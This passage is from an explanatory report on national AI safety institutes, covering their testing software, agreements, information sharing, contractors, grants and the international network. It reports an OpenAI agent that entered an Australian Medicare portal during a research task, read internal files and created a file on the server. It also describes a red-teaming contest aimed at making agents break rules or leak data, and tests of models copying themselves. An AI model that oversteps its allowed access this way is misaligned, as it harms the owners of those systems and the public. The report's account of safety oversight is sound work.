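Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute rely less on seeing models first and do more to support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for customers. The institute's free testing software, Inspect, could become the standard tool for these firms, which would lower the cost of starting one. The institute could also help the government decide what a firm must be able to do before it checks AI systems in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service would then certify qualifying firms, giving public bodies a list of suppliers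 and helping the firms win private customers.

They also want the institute to lead research on problems that governments have neglected, such as how to verify that a developer or country is keeping its promises about AI, and how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. The institute would plan this work with ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious, high-risk research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think other countries might accept the institute as an honest broker because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers.

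Much of the institute's current work needs nobody's permission. In 2026 it studied 177,000 tools that AI agents use, tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological software, and measured the hacking abilities of models that anyone could download. Like other customers, it can also test a closed model after release, although the developer might not switch off the safeguards for it.

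The economic case for the assurance plan is less secure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government estimate that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. The industry now adds a little over £1 billion, so it would have to grow nearly twentyfold in a few years. The institute would also help set requirements for firms that use its software and hire from the same small pool of specialists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that ministers would have to widen its remit deliberately.

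The institute's staff could easily end up with too much to do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against this and give funding research as an example of what to avoid, but the institute already funds research. By February 2026, the Alignment Project had £27 million from the institute and its partners and had chosen its first 60 projects. Adding work on industry standards and verification would leave less time for testing unless the budget grew.

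Early access also helps the institute recruit. Some researchers accept lower pay there because they can examine models that few outsiders have seen, and they might leave if the work became mainly advice on procurement. If the institute lost early access, the delay in testing would harm the public more than the loss of staff. Tests after a release can still help hospitals and banks protect themselves, but they come too late for the developer to fix a flaw before anyone can exploit it.

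## How can one institute advise other governments?

A government with no testers of its own can still learn from another country's safety institute. The advice may come through a formal agreement, a borrowed expert, free software, a published study or a private warning. However, the institute is often least free to share the findings that the government needs most.

### Agreements between institutes

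The UK and US institutes set an early pattern with a non-binding memorandum of understanding. UK Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan and US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo signed it on 1 April 2024, as Donelan told MPs in *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024).

According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, do research together, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also meant to share information "across the breadth of their activities", as far as national laws and contracts allowed. So if a developer's contract with the UK institute forbids sharing a result, the memorandum doesn't help the US institute get it.

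The institutes did more on testing than they had promised by examining OpenAI's o1 together before its release. They were still cooperating in July 2026, when they assessed Kimi K3, although both countries had changed governments and both institutes had changed their names.

Britain agreed a partnership with Canada on 20 May 2024, six months before the Canadian institute opened. The terms included shared priority access to Britain's new public supercomputers, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024). BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* describes a later Canadian contribution to the Alignment Project, a British-led research fund.

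Some agreements involve neither Britain nor the United States. Two weeks after announcing a memorandum with Britain in *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024), Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced one such arrangement, with the EU, in *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024).

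The *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) is a good example of the detailed terms of such an agreement. Each side has 30 days to name the officials in charge, and together they have 180 days to write a work plan. Each pays its own costs and can leave with six months' notice. Officials must generally treat what they receive as confidential and give notice before they pass it on. The memorandum does not authorise them to share classified or other protected information, which would exclude many of the most worrying test results.

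### Lending staff and helping new institutes

A visiting expert can teach things that testers rarely write down, such as how to tell whether a model has really failed a task or the test is broken. Governments have been cautious about committing to these visits. The UK and the US agreed only to explore them, while the UK and Canada went slightly further by promising to put measures in place for secondments. In May 2026, the UK–Australia memorandum "open[ed] the door" to exchanges, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

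The caution is understandable, since a team of 30 that lends two people loses about 7% of its staff. But a small institute may gain more from learning a method properly than it loses from a few months without them.

An institute probably benefits most from help before it has settled its pay, security rules and computing arrangements. Australia signed its memorandum with Britain while it was still setting up its institute. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says that officials hoped to draw on foreign expertise and build technical skill at home.

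Britain has also influenced other countries by going first. Japan's prime minister, for example, set out to match the size of Britain's institute, though headcount is much easier to copy than the ability to recruit.

### Software and published studies

The UK institute released its free Inspect software in May 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds the tasks, the solver sets out how the model will attempt them and which tools it will use, and the scorer marks the results. Another institute can change one part and keep the rest.

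Suppose British testers have written requests that check whether a model refuses to help with fraud. Kenyan officials could translate them into Swahili and keep the same solver and scorer. If the model refused 95% of the requests in English but only 70% in Swahili, the language or the translation would be the likely cause, because nothing else had changed. Kenya would have learned about its own risks without building testing software.

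Inspect, the UK institute's testing software, is probably its most widely used form of advice, since several other national institutes run their tests on it. But a new team can't learn how to run a testing laboratory from software. In 2026 the institute also produced an Engineering Playbook, though written guidance is useful only to governments with engineers to follow it.

One institute can advise other governments by publishing its studies. In April 2026 the UK institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as possible partners, and promised that Britain would publish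 best practice on evaluations in July.

Kendall had an incentive to praise her own department's institute, but the interest seems to have been real, since Britain signed agreements with Australia and Germany within about two months of her remarks. It is harder to show that a foreign government changed a policy because of the Mythos study.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report advises many governments at once. Britain commissioned it with the support of the other countries at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, chairs it. The UK institute provides the secretariat. More than 100 independent experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Governments nominate the panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in.

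This gives the writers more freedom than the UN's climate panel, whose member governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. When researchers disagree, Bengio's team describes the range of opinion instead of negotiating a common position. The 2026 edition, for example, reports that experts differ widely over how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI.

The report doesn't recommend particular policies, but it describes an "evidence dilemma" for ministers, who may adopt useless rules if they act early and may leave the public exposed if they wait for firm proof. The 2026 edition also reports that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, but that most such risk management was still voluntary. A minister in a country with no AI developers could learn from this how much the public's protection depends on promises by foreign companies.

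There is less evidence about what governments have done with the report. The team timed its editions for the summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, so delegates had the same account of the research. That may have improved the discussions, but ministers seldom say which document changed their minds. The report is also slow for such a fast-moving field. Bengio's team issued two shorter updates in late 2025, but a ministry worried about a model released last week would have to ask an institute.

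### What should the British and Americans share?

Britain and the United States know more than the other members of the Network because they have had better access to developers. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for their institutes to decide what to pass on.

Sharing information has three main benefits in this scheme. It helps institutes agree on risks and standards, so developers face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to a country with weak rules. It builds trust in the two institutes that know most. It also lets other institutes contribute to research sooner. The main risks are that developers stop cooperating if institutes pass on their secrets, and that a leak helps a rival state or a criminal.

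If sharing a piece of information would do some good, officials then ask whether it is proprietary or otherwise sensitive, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security. If the answer to both questions is clearly no, the information is a "No Brainer" and the institutes should share it by default. If the answer to either is yes, it is "High Trust" information, which they should keep from the Network for now but might give to a particular ally. Anything less certain falls into a "Gray Area", where they decide case by case.

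| Information | Possible benefit | Possible harm | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons from running an institute, and research plans | New institutes develop faster and duplicate less | Low | Share by default |
| Standards for evaluations and risk management, and definitions of an AI incident | Institutes form common expectations | Low | Share by default |
| Software such as Inspect | More institutes can run tests | Low | Share by default |
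| Early research results | Less duplication | They may contain ways to make models more capable | Case by case |
| Risk estimates and forecasts | Governments can prepare | They may show criminals which models are worth gaining access to | Case by case |
| Detailed evaluation methods | More institutes can test for dangerous abilities | A leak could help someone draw out those abilities | Case by case |
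| Evaluation results, after a model's release | Institutes agree on what current models can do | Developers may object | Case by case |
| Reports of cyber incidents at developers | Governments can prepare for misuse of a stolen model | They may reveal how to break in | Keep from the Network |
| Evaluation results or model access before release, and trade secrets | Partners learn about a model sooner | Leaks to commercial or foreign rivals | Keep from the Network |

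Thurnherr accepts that these categories are broad and that the balance will change, for example if the institutes gain powers to compel developers. Sharing also has drawbacks that the two questions don't cover. It takes staff time, and institutes that avoid all duplication may end up with a research "monoculture" in which nobody checks anyone else's work.

Suppose the UK institute tests an unreleased American model on 1 March and finds that it can take over a simulated company network without human help. The developer plans to release the model on 1 April.

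1. Before the test, the institute could already have shared Inspect and its standard for what counts as a completed attack. Both are in the first tier.
2. On 1 March the result is High Trust information. The institute tells the developer, and perhaps its American counterpart, but not the Network.
3. On 1 April the result moves to the Gray Area. The institute might tell every member that the model completed the attack, after checking with the developer.
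4. The task design and the instructions that drew out the ability stay in the Gray Area throughout. The institute might reasonably withhold them for much longer than the result.

Under the default rules, Australia's institute would hear about the danger on 1 April at the earliest, the day criminals could start using the model. Australian banks and hospitals would have had no time to prepare. The proposal's main weakness is that it has officials weigh what could happen if a secret leaks, but doesn't ask them to consider what could happen if the receiver doesn't know.

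A limited release makes the timing even harder. When Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, officials could have argued either way about whether it had been released.

An institute can partly solve this by sharing its conclusion without the method behind it. In the example, the UK institute could warn its partners in March that they should urgently fix a certain type of software, without naming the model or describing the attack. Thurnherr suggests a similar approach, with finer categories and less detailed versions of sensitive reports. The institute would still need the developer's agreement if its contract covered the finding.

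### The warning that reached Australia late

In September 2026, Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had entered a government computer system three months earlier. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual public safeguards, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released on 23 November, to reconstruct much of what followed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays the *Guardian*'s dates for the warning to the signals agency and the first reply to OpenAI.

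| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, Australian time | The agent fails to get non-public data from one health agency, then gets into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
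| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and tell the Australian Signals Directorate |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 22 September | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details |
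| 23 September, New York time | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

The safety institute therefore learned of the event about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took roughly 54 days to notice what its agent had done and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. The Australian government then took nine days to inform its own AI experts. Their job includes monitoring and sharing information on emerging AI risks, according to *Keep Australians safe*, published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

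The email was fairly useful. OpenAI explained that its model had made the server carry out instructions without a password, described what the model had read and offered to brief the agency's security staff. But it sent the email to a public inbox. In *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, Hall reports that Albanese complained the company had not used an official channel for reporting cyber incidents.

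OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. It had some reason to wait, because its reviewers had billions of runs to check and a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But the portal stayed vulnerable while OpenAI investigated, and anyone else could have found the same weakness. A two-line warning in August would have let Services Australia start fixing it a month earlier.

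Some experts doubted that this was a hack. In *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, Martin (2026) found archived code showing that the website sent visitors to a guest entrance that needed no password. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, questioned why an agent "reading a website" was getting so much attention. These are reasonable doubts about how the agent got in, but they don't explain everything it did afterwards. OpenAI itself said in an email that the model had read internal program files and created a test file on the server.

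The same news report described evidence from Transluce, a non-profit research lab, that agents had used recognised attack techniques against another Australian health agency and two American sites in May and June. Transluce worked from public records and linked the agents to OpenAI. Safety institutes could look for this kind of activity themselves without waiting for a developer to disclose it.

OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company promised to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to identify and disclose such incidents. It also offered money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

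Days later, on 1 October, OpenAI told officials in New South Wales that a model had gathered unpublished fire statistics from a state agency, probably in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the company disclosed four more incidents that month, rated two of them critical, and again discovered or disclosed them months late.

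Nothing published suggests that the UK safety institute knew about the Medicare portal and could have warned Australia, and it had no power to require OpenAI to share that information. Britain and Australia had signed their memorandum less than four weeks before the breach, but it dealt with capabilities, research and testing practice.

Thurnherr's proposal would not have given it a clear answer even if it had known. The proposal withholds detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers from the Network because they could help a thief steal a model. In Australia, however, the developer's model carried out the intrusion, and the victim was a government. A victim needs to know at once, whatever the developer would prefer, so such incidents should have their own category, with early warning as the default.

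Governments could set this up without waiting for a treaty. Each could publish one contact point staffed day and night, and developers could agree to send a first notice within a few days of finding an incident, even if the details might change. The contact point's staff would need to tell the country's safety institute the same day. That last step alone could have saved Australia about eight days.

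### When advice isn't enough

Governments need staff with time to act on the advice they receive. Services Australia, which has a 24-hour security centre, still took five days to find OpenAI's email and confirm the problem. A smaller government might have needed a foreign expert to confirm it. Even some established advisers have few people to lend. Canada's institute, for example, gets only about A$10 million a year, by the ADM+S Centre's figures.

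An adviser may also withhold information to protect its own country's AI industry. Thurnherr asks what Britain and the United States would gain or lose, and counts losing a lead in AI as a risk of sharing. This is a normal concern for a government, but it means partners can't always take an adviser's silence as a sign of safety. Diplomacy can also make an adviser hold back. When Kendall announced closer work with middle powers, she added that it should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States, whose largest cloud companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power.

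A government receiving advice can partly protect itself by asking for the method as well as the conclusion, and by repeating a small part of the test. Advice from two institutes with different commercial interests is better still, if they haven't both relied on the same evaluation.

Secrecy is a harder problem to solve. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States can exchange classified findings through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with New Zealand, but Kenya and Singapore are not members. Even within the partnership, an intelligence agency may receive a warning and not pass it on to the safety institute. Australia's signals agency knew of the Medicare breach about four days before the country's safety institute did, although both belong to the same government.

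An adviser can reduce the problem by writing two versions of a warning, a classified one that explains the attack and another that gives only the systems that need fixing and the deadline. Australia and Canada's memorandum allows separate arrangements for exchanging information, so their institutes could agree on the format of such a warning before they need to send one.

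## How do institutes work with smaller organisations?

The UK institute has bought, borrowed and funded other people's work since it began as the Taskforce. On 24 July 2023, five weeks after Hogarth's appointment, the Taskforce hired Trail of Bits, an American cybersecurity firm, to develop tests of hacking ability. The Taskforce could hardly have recruited a team with the same skills in that time.

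### What each side needs

A safety institute may need a virologist for three months and an expert on power grids for the next three. Permanent posts for both would be wasteful, and civil service pay might not attract either of them. Contracting an outside organisation is quicker than hiring. For example, Stotles' *CNI Monitoring* reports that RAND Europe, a non-profit, received £348,959 to work out how to monitor AI risks in critical infrastructure.

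Outside groups may also try ideas that the developers neglect, and might find strategies that work. Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for the UK institute, thinks the companies' safety teams have settled on a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly through groupthink. When he moved, he thought that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, a view he called "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI* (2026). Some research does still need a developer's full access to its newest models.

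Smaller organisations usually need money and computing power, and may also need legal protection for tests that involve weapons. Even the UK institute buys legal advice. Local Government Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute appoints law firm to £1m contract* describes its one-year deal with Dentons, which few non-profits could afford. Working for a government gives a little-known group credibility with developers, but it doesn't guarantee access to unreleased models, because a developer that trusts the institute may not trust its contractors.

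### The UK Taskforce's eleven partners

The Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023) named six partners. Before the Bletchley summit, ARC Evals, the non-profit now called METR, was to assess risks just beyond the capabilities of existing models. It had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, checking whether they could copy themselves and gather resources without human help. RAND and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, joined this work. Trail of Bits covered cybersecurity, the Collective Intelligence Project covered social effects, and the Center for AI Safety handled relations with other scientists.

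OpenMined, a non-profit that joined the Taskforce in October, lists the other four newcomers as Advai, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific and Apollo Research. Computer Weekly reported that Apollo would help the Taskforce understand how people might lose control of AI systems. OpenMined was to build software for safety research shared between governments and outside organisations.

The Taskforce bought the cyber work through short contracts. Contracts Finder (2023), a government register, has three notices for Trail of Bits: £164,700 for the first four weeks, £88,000 for two weeks in September, and £406,100 for the six weeks to 30 October, two days before the summit opened. Together they average about £55,000 a week. Short contracts let the Taskforce change its plans or drop a poor supplier, but a small firm can't easily hire people on a promise of two weeks' work.

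Much of the early buying involved no competition. In September 2023 the government paid Faculty, a British AI company, £487,325 for research that it said only Faculty could supply. The notice mentions a "unique capability" but doesn't describe it (Find Tender, *AI Safety Research Services*). Early in 2024 the new institute made direct awards worth £2.2 million in total to Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, Pattern Labs, Trail of Bits and Rethink Priorities. Faculty received 47% of that, for work that included fake emails designed to trick readers and ways around models' safeguards (Contracts Finder).

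The public record contains more about what the institute bought than about how useful it was, though repeat business gives some indication. The institute extended its first contract with Pattern Labs, an American start-up, raising its value from £195,434 to £293,151, and then awarded the company a second worth £459,875. Under the second contract, Pattern Labs agreed to meet an institute researcher every week and to produce, among other things, sets of requests that models should refuse. PublicTechnology noted that the company was still in "stealth mode", so the institute was evidently willing to hire a firm with almost no public profile.

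METR is probably the best example of how a partner's role can grow. In 2023 the Taskforce asked it for help with basic tests. By August 2026 the UK institute planned to have METR review the institute's failure to contain AI agents during a cyber test.

### Who received the money

Ten suppliers account for £16.5 million in published awards. The institute has other contracts, and some of the award figures are maximums rather than sums already paid.

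| Supplier | Main work | Total published value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Cyber and autonomy evaluations | £5.23 million | Contracts Finder, Find a Tender |
| Frontier Economics | Projects set as research needs arise | £3 million | Contracts Finder |
| Smarter Society | Running a fund for outside evaluations | £2.3 million | Contracts Finder |
| Faculty | Misuse and safeguards research | £1.84 million | Contracts Finder, Find a Tender |
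| Dentons | Legal advice | £1 million | Local Government Lawyer |
| Trail of Bits | Cyber evaluations, safeguards | £0.91 million | Contracts Finder |
| Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluations, safeguards | £0.75 million | Contracts Finder |
| Mila | International AI Safety Report | £0.72 million | Find a Tender |
| Gryphon Scientific | Safety research | £0.39 million | Contracts Finder |
| RAND Europe | Risks to critical infrastructure | £0.35 million | Stotles |

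The figures only partly support a common complaint among small organisations, that established firms win government contracts because they know the procedures and can wait to be paid. The larger commercial firms, Faculty, Frontier Economics and Dentons, account for about 35% of the total. Non-profits account for 38%, but about four-fifths of that share comes from a single award to Rethink Priorities.

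That award, for up to £5 million, went to the British arm of the charity Rethink Priorities in July 2025. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized enterprises. Quality counted for 70% of the score and price for 20%, which helps a specialist group that can't undercut a big consultancy. However, the competition was open only to suppliers already on a government purchasing list, and Rethink Priorities had done a much smaller job for the institute the year before.

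Official size labels make it easy to underestimate how much went to small groups. The government's notices from early 2024 list both Rethink Priorities and Pattern Labs as not being small or medium-sized, though Rethink Priorities was a research charity and Pattern Labs was a start-up in stealth mode.

The institute has also tried to increase the number of suppliers. It hoped to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace" by hiring a series of partners, according to one notice, *AI Strategic Business Partner*. Smarter Society ran a fund with a similar purpose, to buy many more tests of dangerous capabilities than the institute's own staff could write.

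### Research grants and the Alignment Project

A contract suits an institute that knows what it wants. When nobody knows which approach will work, a grant lets researchers propose their own.

For its first grant scheme, the UK institute chose 20 projects on the risks of using AI in systems such as hospitals, banks and power grids. In March 2025 it opened a Challenge Fund, which offered universities and non-profits anywhere in the world £50,000 to £200,000 per project (AI Security Institute's *Grants*). The fund had £5 million in total, according to SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, enough for at least 25 projects.

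The Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend, is much larger. It began on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million (about $20 million). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year, so the new fund was a big addition.

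The first partners included the Canadian institute and the research organisation CIFAR, two British public research funders, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropic and investment funds. At the launch, the UK government announced that Amazon was offering up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Private investors could also back start-ups that came out of the research.

Selection had four steps, which the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* describes:

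1. Applicants had six weeks to send a short proposal. The institute judged its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and whether the team could deliver it.
2. Each shortlisted team spent four weeks improving its plan and budget with a "research sponsor" assigned to it.
3. A panel that excluded those sponsors scored the full applications. Each funder could also score them by its own criteria.
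4. Winners signed a funding agreement. The British government's version was not open to negotiation, but other funders could set different terms.

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 but was short of money, so Irving appealed publicly for another £13 million to £17 million to fund about 100 promising proposals. By February 2026 new partners had supplied £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, bringing the total to £27 million. Other new partners included Microsoft and Australia's safety institute (AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*).

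The institute announced 60 awards that month, about three months after it had planned to notify applicants. The winners came from eight countries, and about one in 13 applications succeeded. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and averaged £450,000 if all the money went to these projects.

Some of the projects are far from ordinary AI engineering. A team led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT is applying the economics of incentives to AI systems, including to what a system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers could better predict what kind of model training will produce. The non-profit LawZero is building an AI system in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them in plain language that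 people can inspect.

Canada used the common selection process to fund its own researchers. CIFAR paid for four Canadian projects through the Canadian institute's research programme, two of them by researchers at the Alberta institute Amii (2026). A country with a modest budget can therefore use Britain's reviewers and still decide how to spend its own money.

It is too early to say what the research has achieved. Projects last a year by default, and some may take two, so many that began after the February announcement will finish in 2027 or later. Good results would also need time to reach the companies that train models.

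In February ministers promised the fund would have a second round in the summer. By August applications were closed, and the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* called another such programme in 2026 "unlikely". The institute gave no reason there, but said it expected to offer other academic grants. Any group that had hired a researcher in the hope of a summer grant would have had to find the salary elsewhere.

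### Contests and the American consortium

Public contests can help institutes reach people who would never bid for a contract. In spring 2025 the UK institute supported a public red-teaming contest run by Gray Swan, a security start-up, with about $170,000 in prizes. Participants sent 1.8 million attacks to 22 AI agents, trying to make them break their rules, for example by leaking private data. More than 60,000 attacks succeeded, at under $3 in prize money each, though many of the attacks were similar. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that attacks often worked on several models and that more capable models were not reliably harder to fool.

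Singapore used a contest to find problems that English-speaking testers would miss. In late 2024, its government and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together people from nine Asian countries to test AI models for cultural bias in their own languages. A contest would be a bad way to test whether models can help someone make biological weapons, because the organisers would be paying strangers to find dangerous information and trusting them to keep it secret.

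The US institute tried to bring everyone into one consortium, which began in February 2024 with more than 200 members, from the largest developers to universities and civil society groups. Members joined working groups on subjects such as red-teaming and measuring capabilities. They generally signed a cooperative research agreement, to which a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but not money under American law. A non-profit with six staff had to decide whether it could spare someone for the meetings, which OpenAI could do easily.

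The consortium gave small groups a way to comment on government guidance, but it's hard to trace any particular result to it. The groups were also affected when the government changed. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that a revised agreement had dropped references to AI safety and fairness and asked members to work on reducing "ideological bias". A group that had joined to study discrimination now belonged to a project with different aims.

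The US institute has instead used contracts for specific work. In October 2025 Signature Science announced an agreement, worth up to $3 million, to develop tests of models' chemical and biological abilities (Intelligence Community News' *NIST CAISI awards Signature Science BOA*). The institute can place orders as it needs them, so the company is not guaranteed the full amount.

### Independence and conflicts of interest

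OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, the company said this would affect only how many projects the fund could support, not which ones were chosen. But the rules allowed every funder to score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI may have chosen not to, and the institute could show whether it did by publishing which funders scored which proposals.

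A developer's money is still useful, and a pooled fund is better than a direct payment from a company to the people who test its models. The harder problem is that the money keeps coming from the same few sources. According to the *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, the forum helped allocate more than $10 million through the AI Safety Fund. Longterm Wiki lists Apollo Research and Faculty among the recipients, and both had been partners of the UK Taskforce. An evaluator in this position has reasons to please both the government and the industry it is checking.

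Relying on a government alone isn't safe either, as the cancelled summer round showed. Private foundations are a third source of funding. They have their own preferences, but they don't sell the models. The Future of Life Institute's *Alignment Research Center* (2023) recorded a recommended grant of $1.4 million for ARC Evals in July 2023. In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer, including as independent evaluators.

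Some people also hold several roles at once. Yoshua Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board and founded LawZero, one of its grantees (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Mila, which he founded, received its contract for the report without competition. In 2023 Paul Christiano advised the UK Taskforce while it was working with ARC Evals, part of a research centre he had co-founded.

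None of this shows favouritism. The field is small, and a board that excluded everyone with a link to a possible grantee would lose many of the people best able to judge the science. Publishing who withdrew from each decision would take little effort and address most of the concern.

Staff movement is harder to manage. Heidy Khlaaf, who led Trail of Bits' work for the Taskforce, had earlier led the safety evaluation of an OpenAI model. Irving went from DeepMind to the institute and then co-founded Resolution, a research organisation introduced in an 80,000 Hours interview. He planned to remain an adviser to the institute. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported that Faculty had placed an employee in the science department, which then housed the UK institute. The article raised fears that companies were gaining too much influence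 over AI policy.

A ban on such moves would leave few qualified testers. But the civil service rules that covered the Taskforce's staff don't necessarily bind a contractor's employees, so an institute could write equivalent terms into its contracts. These could require testers to declare shares in developers and job offers from them, and bar anyone negotiating with a developer from accessing that company's models.

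Security is expensive for small organisations. A group that holds dangerous findings needs well-protected computers and someone responsible for them. If a security specialist costs £80,000 a year, employing one for the nine months of Pattern Labs' second contract would use 13% of the contract's value. For a year-long project on the Challenge Fund's minimum grant of £50,000, the specialist would cost more than the grant. Large firms can spread this expense over many clients, which gives them an advantage unrelated to the quality of their research.

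The institute can reduce a smaller organisation's costs by keeping the dangerous part of the work on its own systems. An outside group might write requests that a model should refuse, while officials run them and store the answers. This is slower and teaches the group less, but the group doesn't have to build a secure laboratory.

### What a small team can copy

Suppose a ministry with three officials hires a university group for eight weeks to find out whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice in Swahili. The ministry could start with a short agreement that borrows from Pattern Labs' contract and avoids some of the other problems. It doesn't need a consortium or a £27 million fund.

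The task should be narrow enough that both sides can tell when it is finished. For example, a small group can price a request to write 300 medical questions, have two doctors score a chatbot's answers, and report how often the advice could cause serious harm. A request to "assess the risks of medical chatbots" is too vague. If the first eight weeks go well, the ministry can order more, as the UK institute did with Rethink Priorities.

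Institutes and smaller organisations should agree on publication terms before anyone knows the results. For example, a university's researchers might have the right to publish their method and overall scores 60 days after reporting to the ministry. Officials could ask them to remove details that would help someone cause harm, but could not block a finding for embarrassing the government or the developer. Without this agreement, the university might do the work and have nothing to publish, which would make it hard to recruit good researchers next time.

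The agreement also needs to cover where the chatbot's answers will be stored, who can read them and when the group must delete them. For this test, an ordinary encrypted drive may be enough. If the researchers find something much more dangerous, they should stop, keep the details off email and phone the ministry the same day.

Working with a smaller organisation requires a named official who meets the group every week and can make decisions, and a deputy who covers holidays. OpenAI's warning to Australia went unread in a public inbox for almost 36 hours.

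A university group may want to ask for some of the money upfront. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. A large university can manage this more easily than a new non-profit with salaries due at the end of its first month.

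## What does the international network of institutes do?

Most of the Network's public work is now writing shared guidance. Its ten members finished their first guidance document, meant for small testing groups like this one, in July 2026. The Network started with a wider programme that included AI-generated content and risk assessment, and it published three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025.

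### From Seoul to San Diego

On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition" to develop a network "among key partners". The declaration, in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), did not specify the partners. Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not become founding members. In September, according to CSIS, the US government named Kenya as the last member for the time being. The Network still had the same ten members in July 2026.

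The US Commerce and State departments hosted the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the US institute as first chair. In its mission statement (2024), the network called its members "technical organisations" that aim to advance AI safety. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), the members chose four areas of work: research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and sharing information with countries at every stage of development.

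The meeting had three tracks. One dealt with AI-generated content, such as sexual images of children and voices faked for fraud. Another, on testing, began with a small joint trial that the American, British and Singaporean institutes had led. The third produced a statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, which the EU AI Office coordinated with Britain, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). The members agreed that a risk assessment should be comprehensive, transparent and reproducible, involve many kinds of people, be repeated as models change, and produce results that someone can act on.

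Members met again at the Paris summit in February 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*) and in Vancouver that July. In December they met in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, and the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) describes a draft document that explained the new name as a "re-focus" of the group's priorities.

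### A forum without powers

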